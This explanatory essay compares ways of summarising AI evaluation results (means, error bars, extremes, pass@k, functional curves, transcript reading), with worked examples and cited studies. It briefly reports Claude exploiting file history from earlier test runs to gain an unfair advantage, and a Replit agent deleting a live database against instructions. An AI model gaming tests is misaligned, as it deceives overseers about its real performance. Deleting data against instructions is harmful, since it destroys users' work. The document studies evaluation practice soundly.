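# Averages, extremes, curves and case reading: four ways to summarise what an AI system does

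## Four ways to summarise what an AI system does

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, usually to help people decide something about it, such as whether to release, buy or restrict it. Even a modest evaluation produces more results than anyone can take in, because the testers set the system hundreds of questions or tasks, often several times each, and log everything it does on the way to each answer. Whoever reports on the evaluation therefore has to summarise the results, and the choice of summary can change which of two systems appears better. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field and classified its methods partly by how evaluators summarise results. They distinguished four ways: give an average; give the best or worst results; describe how performance changes with some feature of the task, such as its difficulty; or read what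 the system did and describe it in words.

### Items, runs, transcripts and harnesses

An *item*, or task, is one question or job in a test. A *run* is one attempt by the system at one item. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and recommends several per item because a model's output varies between attempts.

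When a chatbot answers a quiz question, a run is a prompt and a reply. Much current testing concerns agents, which take many steps, call tools such as a web browser or a command line, and change files or databases as they go. The *transcript* is the full record of such a run. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding assistants, includes in the transcript the user's messages, the agent's replies, its tool calls and file edits, its attempts to check its own work, and the final state of the code. What the agent writes in a transcript can differ from what it achieved. In Anthropic's example, an agent says at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, and the only way to confirm this is to look for the reservation in the database.

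A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness can account for a large part of it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which maintains the games, reports results for Astra, OpenAI's newest model, under two harnesses. Under the first, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7%. The second harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. Under that one, Astra scored 98.6% at the same reasoning effort setting and 99.9% at its best setting.

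### What a complete evaluation would describe

Burden and colleagues write that an evaluation would ideally describe the full distribution of a system's behaviour for every possible input. This distribution is written P(y | x), the probability of each behaviour y given each input x. For a system that answers customers' emails, the complete description would give the probability of each possible action, such as paying a refund, refusing it or paying the wrong person, for every email that a customer could write.

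Nobody can produce this, first of all because no test contains every input. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that readers of a test score easily confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the test, while *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and NIST says analysts must calculate them differently. Estimating generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy requires an assumption about how the questions in the test relate to those outside it.

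An agent's score also varies by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-Bench-Verified, a test in which agents repair 500 real software faults and automated checks judge the repairs. They combined three models with two harnesses and two settings of "temperature", which controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. Each of the twelve combinations went through the whole test ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. The same combination's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst passes. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not eliminate the variation. The researchers attribute what remained to factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers process requests in batches. Two runs at the same item often diverged within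 the first few per cent of the text and went on to different solutions.

That is a very large experiment for the field, but it yields only ten runs per item for each combination. Ten runs will usually distinguish a 20% chance of success from an 80% one, but they provide almost no information about a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts.

The behaviour y also contains far more detail than a score. Marking a single run "pass" or "fail" discards most of that detail. Podivilov and colleagues point out that an agent can pass a narrow check and still be unreliable or overconfident, while another can fail the check after correctly locating the bug. Publishing every transcript would not let readers judge the behaviour for themselves, because the 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified came to more than 25 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is more than any team could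 read.

### The four summaries

An *aggregate summary* is one statistic computed over a set of items, usually the mean score. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, a set of lecture notes that predates the survey he later co-wrote, gave it a general form. Let M be the set of items and E[R(π, μ)] the score that system π can expect on item μ, averaged over runs. Then:

average = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over all items μ in M

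Here p(μ) is the weight of each item, and the weights add up to one. Most reports weight every item equally, which amounts to claiming that all the items are equally common or equally important in the reader's intended use. Astra's 62.7% is an aggregate summary because it is one percentage for the whole set of games.

An *extreme summary* is the best or worst result found over a set of items, runs, prompts or setups. Burden and colleagues give the possibility of an accident as a worst case and the best performance over a set of prompts as a best case. In Hernández-Orallo's notation, the worst case is the smallest value of E[R(π, μ)] over the items in M, and the best case is the largest. Astra's 99.9% is an extreme over setups, the best score that ARC Prize observed across two harnesses and six settings of reasoning effort. The 62.7% figure is also an extreme, since it is the highest of the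 six scores under the first harness, where the lowest was 17.5%. A single published figure can be both an average over items and a maximum over setups, and a reader who misses that it is a maximum will mistake the system's best result for its usual one.

A *functional summary* describes how performance changes with a feature of the item. For each level that Astra completed, ARC Prize plotted the number of actions it needed against the median number among people who had completed that level. The plot shows how Astra fares on levels that take people few actions and on levels that take them many. The accompanying figures (fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average) are aggregates. A functional summary can also describe quantities other than a success rate, such as the spread of an agent's scores. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate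 ordinary business software, reports that this spread is widest on complex tasks that involve several applications and narrowest on simple operations within one.

*Manual inspection* means that people read outputs or transcripts and describe what happened, which can reveal details that a percentage cannot show. For example, ARC Prize reported from replays of Astra's games that the model kept its notes in a compact algebraic shorthand it had invented, with symbols for object positions, control locations and the order of planned moves.

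The four ways overlap. Burden and colleagues found the line between aggregate and functional summaries "sometimes blurry". For example, separate averages for easy, medium and hard items are both an average split into categories and an imprecise function of difficulty with three points. Case reading can also turn into averaging. In *AgentLens*, language models replace human readers. They review each transcript, cite evidence for their verdicts and score the agent on five dimensions, such as whether it followed instructions and how pleasant it was to work with. Podivilov and colleagues then take the plain mean of those five scores and the result of the automated checks. They also publish the written reviews, with links to the transcripts, so that a developer can trace the score to the event behind it.

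### Who uses which

Burden and colleagues surveyed more than 125 papers, annotated each for its goals, its methods and its authors' professional culture, and identified six schools of evaluation, which they call "paradigms". Four of the six typically report an aggregate, alone or with something else.

| Paradigm | What its practitioners do | Papers | Share | Typical summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
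| Benchmarking | Compare systems on a standard set of items | 72 | 57% | Aggregate |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system arrives at its answers | 18 | 14% | Aggregate or manual inspection |
| Construct-oriented | Infer an underlying ability from the responses | 15 | 12% | Functional |
| Evals | Look for unsafe behaviour, often by provoking it | 13 | 10% | Extreme or aggregate |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Seek guarantees or bounds on behaviour, with methods from software and control engineering | 10 | 7.9% | Extreme |
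| Real-world impact | Measure what changes when people use the system, often in trials | 4 | 3.2% | Aggregate |

The counts for each paradigm add up to more than the total number of papers because a few papers belong to two paradigms. "Evals" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday usage, where engineers, including those at Anthropic, call any test of an AI system an eval.

Each group's choice of summary depends on what it wants. Someone who compares twenty systems needs one figure for each on a common scale. An engineer who has to vouch for a self-driving car cares about the worst thing it might do, and a good average gives little assurance about that. Psychologists who want to explain a system's answers vary one feature of the task at a time and see how the answers change, which almost automatically gives them a function.

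The shares are a rough guide at best. They count paradigms, so the 57% for benchmarking is not the proportion of papers that report an average. The surveyors also chose the papers themselves, favouring variety and work from the previous five years, and they concede that benchmarking may be overrepresented. Manual inspection is probably more common than its share in the table, because much of it is never published. Anthropic says its teams regularly read transcripts and do not take a score at face value until someone has read them.

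Evaluators can also report several summaries of the same runs. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures how much an agent gains from ready-made instructions for a task, reports averages, two measures of repeated runs, scores for each task and a count of the types of failure. Its designers release every task's result because an average would hide the tasks on which the instructions did harm.

### Two systems with the same average

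An invented example shows how much the summaries can differ even when they describe the same results. Systems A and B each attempt 100 items, 20 at each of five levels of difficulty. A always succeeds at the two easiest levels, succeeds in 80% of runs at level 3 and 20% at level 4, and never succeeds at level 5. B succeeds in 60% of runs at every level. The table gives the chance of success in one run, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, and the chance that all five do, assuming that runs on the same item are independent.

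| Level | A: one run | A: at least one of five | A: all five | B: one run | B: at least one of five | B: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 3 | 80% | over 99% | 33% | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 67% | under 1% | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| Mean | 60% | 73% | 47% | 60% | 99% | 8% |

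Systems A and B have the same average score, but their results differ when each item is run five times. If the user can recognise a correct answer and discard the rest, as a programmer with good automated checks can, B is much better because it succeeds at least once on 99% of items, against 73% for A. If every attempt must succeed, as when an agent deals with paying customers, A is better. It succeeds on all five runs for 47% of items, against 8% for B.

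The ranking of A and B reverses again when the extremes are taken over items instead of runs. A's worst item has a success rate of zero and B's has one of 60%, so B has the better worst case on Hernández-Orallo's definition, although A does better when all five runs must succeed. A worst-case result is therefore hard to interpret unless the report specifies whether it is the worst of the items or of the runs.

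A looks a good deal like some real agents. Bjarnason and colleagues report that Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% of the software faults on an average run with one of the two harnesses. It solved 76.2% of the faults at least once in five runs and 49.1% in all five. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every fault, those figures would have been about 99% and 10%. The weaker DeepSWE-preview, with the other harness, averaged 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the faults at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five, where equal chances would have given about 88% and less than 1%. Both models must therefore have solved some faults nearly every time and others hardly ever. The figures for repeated runs do not show how the two groups of faults differ.

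Two models can also tie on their best scores. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model each reached 0.80 in their best run, but the Qwen model's scores varied so much from run to run that its best was not reproducible.

In the invented example, difficulty separates the items A can do from those it cannot. Plotted against level, A's success rate crosses 50% between levels 3 and 4, and B's never does. (With real data, an analyst must first fit such a curve to noisy results.) A reader can use the curve to estimate success rates for a different mix of work. A firm whose jobs are all at levels 1 and 2 can expect A to succeed every time and B six times in ten. If the jobs are split equally between levels 4 and 5, the expected rates are 10% for A and 60% for B. The average of 60% that A and B share holds only for a firm whose jobs are spread over the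 levels as the test items are. These estimates depend on accurate difficulty ratings for both the test items and the firm's own jobs.

Suppose, finally, that people read the transcripts and find that B's successes at level 5 are invalid. Anthropic found a similar problem in some internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the file history left by earlier runs. B can expect 60 successes on a single pass through the test, 12 of them at level 5. Without those 12, its mean falls to 48%, while A, which had no successes at level 5, stays at 60%. B's chance of at least one success in five attempts drops from 99% to 79%, and its curve now crosses 50% between levels 4 and 5. The original curve might have made a careful reader suspicious, since few systems do as well on the hardest items as on the easiest, but only the transcripts could show whether the successes were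 valid.

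## The case for reporting an average

Most reports of AI tests lead with one average. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, reviewed results from 3,867 papers on 2,298 benchmark datasets and found that researchers had reported a single metric for 77.2% of the datasets. The most common metric was accuracy, which is the mean of item scores of 1 or 0. Blagec and colleagues acknowledge that a single metric makes models quick to compare, but they think most of the metrics in use can reflect performance poorly. Benchmark builders and statisticians have better arguments for the mean than quick comparison.

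### What a mean is good for

A benchmark gives every system the same items and scores them by the same rule, so no developer can gain an advantage by picking easier questions. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme that works this way, supplying "common data, metrics and scoring", as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme also withholds the test data from developers so that the items do not enter a model's training data and inflate its score.

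A mean also uses every result. Its chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so quadrupling the number of items halves the error. By contrast, the worst result depends on one item, and the success rate on the hardest fifth of items depends on only a fifth of the data.

The main argument for reporting an average is that it can be used to estimate totals. Suppose each failure costs a firm £10 to put right and the firm expects 10,000 jobs. With a system that succeeds 60% of the time, the expected bill is 10,000 × 0.4 × £10, or £40,000. The bill is the same for the invented systems A and B, although A fails only on hard items and B fails on all kinds. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), on the testing of optimisation software, calls the arithmetic mean "natural" when the aim is to estimate expected performance. Nematallah (2026)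 argues similarly in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* that a buyer who wants to minimise the total running time of several programs should compare computers by a mean that ranks them by that total, however much the individual times vary.

This argument holds only if losses add up, so that ten failures are ten times as bad as one, and the test items resemble those the system will handle in use. A firm whose agent can wipe out a year's savings with one wrong payment does not meet the first condition.

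### Two accuracies and their standard errors

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) bases its analysis on the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The two need different margins of error because generalized accuracy has an additional source of variation. When a tester repeats a test to measure benchmark accuracy, the items stay the same, so the score changes only because the system's behaviour varies between runs. To measure generalized accuracy, the tester also draws new items, which may be easier or harder than the old ones.

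The *standard error* measures how much the score would typically vary between such repetitions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the interval were recalculated for each repetition, it would contain the true value in about 95 out of 100.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the algebra. Miller, who works at Anthropic, splits the score on each item into x, the system's expected score on that item, and a chance deviation with variance σ². For n items drawn independently, with one run each:

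variance of the mean score = (Var(x) + average σ²) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. Var(x) measures how much the system's success rate differs from item to item, and the average σ² measures how much its results differ between runs on the same item. The standard error for generalized accuracy includes both terms. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so Var(x) is left out.

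If a run succeeds with probability p, its result has variance p(1 − p). System A's results vary between runs only at levels 3 and 4. System B has a 60% chance of success on every item, so all its variance comes from differences between runs. The table gives the results for their 100 items, with standard errors in percentage points.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between items, Var(x) | 0.176 | 0 |
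| Average variance between runs at the same item | 0.064 | 0.240 |
| Standard error for generalized accuracy, one run per item | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Standard error for generalized accuracy, five runs per item | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Standard error for benchmark accuracy, one run per item | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Standard error for benchmark accuracy, five runs per item | 1.1 | 2.2 |

With one run per item, the interval for generalized accuracy is 60% plus or minus about 9.6 points for both systems. The interval for benchmark accuracy is just as wide for B but only plus or minus 5 points for A, because running the same items again would change A's results at only two of the five levels.

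An analyst with one run per item cannot see this difference. Both systems produce about 60 ones and 40 zeros, and the usual formula, √(s(1 − s)/n) with s as the mean score, gives 4.9 points for both. Without difficulty labels, the analyst needs at least two runs per item to separate the two kinds of variance. The figure of 4.9 for A is also correct only if the test's author drew the items at random from a population in which the five levels are equally common. If the author instead took 20 items from each level, the mix of levels is fixed, and A's standard error for generalized accuracy falls to 2.5 as well.

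Extra runs per item help B far more than A, because most of A's variance comes from differences between items, and only adding items can reduce that part. Miller works out a case between the two, in which the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs per item give a third less variance than one run does, and six give five ninths less, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

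Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature as a shortcut to removing the noise. On true-or-false questions with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero turns every rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance for a single run is unchanged. If the rates are spread evenly from one third to 1 instead, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%, so the tester is then measuring a different system.

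Items often come in families, and the simple formula then gives a standard error that is too small. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP without allowing for families and 1.34 points after allowing for them. For MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the figures were 0.86 and 1.62. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, cites a rule from survey sampling that the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of items in a family and ρ is the correlation between their scores. Miller's figures for MGSM imply a ρ of about 0.28, so its 2,500 items give an average about as precise as 700 independent ones would.

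Two systems can be compared more precisely if they attempt the same items. The analyst subtracts one system's score from the other's on each item and calculates the standard error of the average difference. If the same items are hard for both systems, much of the luck in the draw of items cancels out. When the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. Pairing doesn't make the comparison of A and B more precise, because every item is equally hard for B. The standard error of their difference is 6.9 points, so one would have to lead by nearly 14 points for the 95% interval to exclude a tie.

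Most evaluators still skip these calculations and publish a mean with no error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for doing them.

### Mixed models and NIST's results

Keller and colleagues recommend a further method, the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other sciences and rare in AI testing. Instead of averaging scores, the analyst fits one equation for the probability of each result, using all the systems and items together. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) has a simple example, from a task in which language models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers:

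log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β + γ + r

Here p is the probability that a given model answers yes to a given question about a given paper. The term α sets the overall level, and β, γ and r are the effects of the model, the question and the paper. The left-hand side, the log-odds, converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, so that the effects can be added together. The equation is "mixed" because the analyst estimates a separate fixed value for each model and each question, but treats the papers as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how wide that curve is.

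NIST's analysis treats the test items as random draws and uses the value estimated for each item to measure its difficulty. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used the same method to study whether models abandon correct medical answers under pressure from a user. It did so because models resist less on some questions than on others, and an ordinary regression that ignores this understates the standard errors.

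NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes results for 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave intervals much wider than necessary, as it would for A. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula was valid, but several runs per item gave narrower intervals and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the results can support a claim that one model beats another on GPQA-Diamond without supporting a claim that it is better at science questions in general.

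The mixed model also estimates how difficult each item is. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

The mixed model is more precise because it relies on more assumptions. NIST claims the advantage only for models that are "well specified", and adds that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. They cannot tell from the scores alone whether the items are a random sample. Benchmark authors choose and edit their items, and nobody has a list of all "similar questions" to sample from. The intervals also assume a fixed harness. A standard error from Astra's runs under one ARC-AGI-3 harness would not have reflected the 36 points Astra gained under the other.

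### When the test items differ from the work

A's success rate is 100% over levels 1 and 2 and 10% over levels 4 and 5. The 95% interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 50% to 70% and includes neither figure. The interval accounts for chance in which items were drawn from one population, so a reader interested in a different population can't rely on it.

Defenders of the mean reply that the problem is the weights. Equal weights are a default, and a firm can replace them with each level's share of its own workload. If a share w of the jobs is at levels 1 and 2 and the rest are at levels 4 and 5, A's expected success rate is 10% + 90% × w. A is better than B when w is above 56%.

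Reweighting is a good answer for a firm that knows its workload and has the scores for each level, but a published grand mean includes neither. Reweighting also reduces precision, because fewer items count. If only the 40 items at levels 1 and 2 matter, B's standard error rises from 4.9 to 7.7 points. And a developer with thousands of customers has no single workload to weight for, so it will probably keep defaulting to equal weights.

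### Averages over groups of people

The people a system serves can differ as much as the items do. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) imagine a test with 90 data points from one group and 10 from another. A system that is right about everyone in the larger group and wrong about everyone in the smaller one scores 90%.

Their remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group. It has a strong record. Barocas and colleagues cite a comparison of five commercial speech-recognition systems, all of which made far more errors with Black speakers than with white ones. They also cite *Gender Shades*, a study of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women or darker-skinned people overall, so separate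 averages by sex and by skin tone would have understated the problem. Later work found that the study led the three companies to address the disparities.

The remedy works less well when groups are small. With ten data points and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 percentage points takes 100 data points per group, so a test that crosses two sexes with six skin tones and five age bands has 60 groups and needs 6,000 data points. Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. If 20 groups do not really differ from the rest, and the tester checks each independently at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ.

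Barocas and colleagues separate exploratory evaluations, which suggest where a disparity may lie, from confirmatory ones, which set out to prove it. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for everything else that affects performance. If one group's photographs have worse lighting, for example, the lighting may explain the gap in scores. They think confirmatory evaluations are most feasible for a small number of important groups with few other factors to account for, and they class most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. A table of scores by group is usually a better reason to test further than to conclude that a disparity exists.

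### Variation between items and within them

NIST found a real counterpart to A and B in BIG-Bench Hard. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", in which the model decides whether an argument is logically valid. The mixed model showed that results on the penguin task varied more from question to question, and less between attempts at the same question, than results on the logic task.

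The difference matters to a user who can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose every item has two possible answers. A majority vote over five runs raises B from 60% to 68%. A's mean stays at 60%, because its rate rises from 80% to 94% at level 3 but falls from 20% to 6% at level 4. A's user would do better to find out which kinds of question A fails and give those to someone else.

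A defender of the mean can accept all of this and publish the variance between and within items beside the average, though this requires repeated runs. Others want more than an average and its variance. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton comment on NIST's draft benchmark guidance, argues that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient". It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs by 14 models, scored on twelve measures of reliability. Its findings are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks.

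Error bars can make the confusion worse. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the uncertainty of an average from the spread of individual outcomes, and warns that people shown only the uncertainty may overestimate the importance of a finding. If A attempted 10,000 items instead of 100, the interval around its mean would shrink to about one point either side, but its success at any single job would still depend almost entirely on that job's level.

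### Which average

Analysts can compute several means from the same results. Olteanu and colleagues take the example of recommender systems, which predict how users will rate films or products. An evaluator can average over ratings, users or items, and the choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose one heavy user supplies 910 ratings and nine others supply ten each. System X predicts 90% of the heavy user's ratings correctly and 50% of everyone else's, while system Y predicts 70% and 90% correctly. X wins by 86% to 72% when the evaluator averages over ratings, but Y wins by 88% to 54% when the evaluator averages over users. A shop that earns money on each sale might prefer to average over ratings, while one that wants to keep its customers might prefer to average over users. Both averages are valid, but a reader cannot interpret the reported figure without knowing which one it is. For this reason,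 *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* requires evaluators to state the weighting rule before anyone reads a ranking.

Scores can also be averaged with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. In an arithmetic mean, a gain on one component makes up for an equal loss on another, whereas a geometric mean penalises imbalance. *VAHBench* (2026), a test of systems that generate long videos, uses a geometric mean to combine three aspects of quality. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same arithmetic mean as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. The geometric mean of success rates across levels is 60% for B and zero for A, because A never succeeds at level 5. *VAHBench* avoids such zeros by replacing very low scores with a small positive floor, but the result for a system like A would then depend heavily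 on the value chosen for the floor.

Nematallah recommends the geometric mean when equal relative changes matter equally, so that going from 1% to 2% matters as much as going from 40% to 80%. When absolute changes matter, Nematallah recommends the arithmetic mean if the measured quantity is proportional to what the reader cares about, and the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) if it is inversely proportional. The choice of mean can change which computer a buyer picks. Among more than 9,000 computers with published benchmark results, one Supermicro machine has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC machine, but the NEC machine's harmonic mean is 19% higher.

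The method of combining results sometimes makes little difference to a ranking. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared the electricity that language models use across seven benchmarks. Ranking the models by total energy and by the geometric mean gave almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.985 to 0.995.

Multiplying the arithmetic mean of success rates by the number of jobs gives the expected number of successes, which the other two means don't provide. An evaluator who switches to a geometric mean to penalise weak spots loses this advantage, and would often do better to report the weak spots themselves.

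### Ranking systems across many tasks

Leaderboards often combine dozens of tasks, and averaging the scores gives a point on one task the same weight as a point on any other. An alternative is to ignore margins and use the *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a system wins. A and B tie on the mean, but if each level counts as a task, A wins three of the five. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, reports that ranking by average position, win rate or Bradley–Terry scores (a relative of chess ratings) gives the same order whenever every model attempts every task, so the main choice is whether to use the margins at all.

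*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical argument for ranking models by win rate instead of the arithmetic mean. It calculates, for each model on a leaderboard, how many tasks' test data a developer would have to include in training to bring that model to the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the win rate. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with 22 models, the medians were 16 and 44.5 subjects. Under a mean, a very large gain on a few tasks can outweigh ordinary results on the rest, whereas under a win rate the most a model can gain from a task is a win over every rival.

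Discarding the margins causes another problem. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) explains that Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, also applies to benchmarks. No procedure that merges separate rankings into one overall ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. With a win rate, for example, the order of two systems can depend on which others are in the comparison. A mean avoids this limit by using the size of each difference, but only if those sizes are comparable between tasks, and the paper notes that different scales and difficulties may make them incomparable. The mean is easier to defend for twenty tasks all scored by success rate than for a mixture of success rates, running times and error scores.

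### Averages in surgical AI

Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, measured several of these effects on real data. They studied software that interprets video of operations, for example by outlining the instruments. Over three years, 92 experts from 68 institutions compiled a list of 18 pitfalls through a Delphi process, in which participants answer questionnaires individually and revise their views after feedback. The researchers also reviewed 46 papers from the field's leading conference in 2023. In 66% of them, the method of aggregation was unclear or missing, and only one reported confidence intervals. A quicker review of 89 papers from 2025, by a single reader, found little improvement.

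Frames from the same operation resemble one another, as do DROP's questions about the same passage. Reinke and colleagues calculated confidence intervals first as if every frame were independent, then allowing for the grouping of frames into videos. Allowing for grouping made the intervals for the main score 2.3 times as wide for instrument outlining, on 2,231 frames from ten operations. It made them 13.3 times as wide for recognising surgical actions, on 3,946 frames from 45 videos.

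The averages also hid a weakness in seven algorithms that outline each instrument separately. The algorithms looked stable on the whole set of frames, but on the 260 frames in which instruments crossed, the median score fell by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one algorithm's fell by 0.52.

Finally, the researchers ranked ten algorithms under six schemes, which gave equal weight to frames, to videos, to phases of the operation or to some combination of these. The winner under 80% of the other schemes differed from the winner under the frame-by-frame ranking. This is evidence about weights rather than means, because the researchers followed the original competition in scoring each algorithm by its 5th percentile, the level it exceeds on 95% of frames. The sample was also small, at ten operations, and where the algorithms' scores were close, small changes in the scheme were enough to reorder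 them.

The experts recommend choosing the aggregation scheme before looking at the results and reporting uncertainty by patient or operation, not by frame. They also advise developers to decide in advance which failures would rule out deployment "regardless of averages".

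## The case for reporting the best and worst results

Engineers in safety-critical industries judge a system by how badly it can fail as well as by how often. The US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) want evaluators of AI agents to pay similar attention to severe failures. They cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A mean success rate counts such a run as one failure, the same as a run that returned the right answer in the wrong format.

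Evaluators of dangerous capabilities care about the best result. If a model can break into a company's network in one attempt out of ten, an attacker who can keep trying will probably get in, so a 10% average understates the danger. One valid success also proves that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, while a failure may only mean that the tester gave it poor instructions or too little time.

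NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks accepts that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the same team as the reliability paper, quotes that line and asks NIST to recommend that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity as well as the mean.

### Best or worst over what

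A best or worst result means little unless the report names what the tester varied and how many tries the tester made.

| What varies | Example of an extreme | What the report should count |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The lowest success rate on any item | Items |
| Runs | At least one success at an item | Runs per item |
| Prompts | The lowest score under any rewording of the instructions | Rewordings |
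| Harnesses and settings | The highest score with any combination of tools, memory and reasoning effort | Combinations |
| Attackers | The most harmful behaviour that anyone provoked | Attackers, and the attempts each one made |

Extremes depend on the number of runs. More runs make a mean more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, but each extra run can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged. A worst case from 20 runs is therefore not comparable to one from 2,000, even for the same system.

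Press coverage in December 2026 shows how easily a reader can mistake an extreme result for a typical one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but the median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168, while the fastest cost about $50.

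The wording of a count can matter too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved the network "in every completed run". That phrase excludes unfinished runs, which count as failures if the model used up its budget but are no evidence against it if a server crashed.

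Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that few accident reports record how much people were using the system. The Replit case shows that an agent can delete a database, but nobody can calculate from it how often that happens.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two statistics describe the extremes over repeated runs. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs at an item succeeds. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each run at an item succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

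pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluator takes the best and worst scores from k runs on each item, then averages each over all items. When k is 1, both averages equal the ordinary mean score. The table extends the five-run results for systems A and B to other values of k.

| Runs (k) | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 66% | 54% | 84% | 36% |
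| 5 | 73% | 47% | 99% | 8% |
| 10 | 78% | 42% | over 99% | under 1% |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | over 99% | under 1% |

As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of items on which the system has any chance of success, and pass^k falls towards the share on which it never fails. These limits are 80% and 40% for A, and 100% and zero for B, which can either succeed or fail at every item. The gap between the two statistics therefore widens most for a system whose results vary from run to run.

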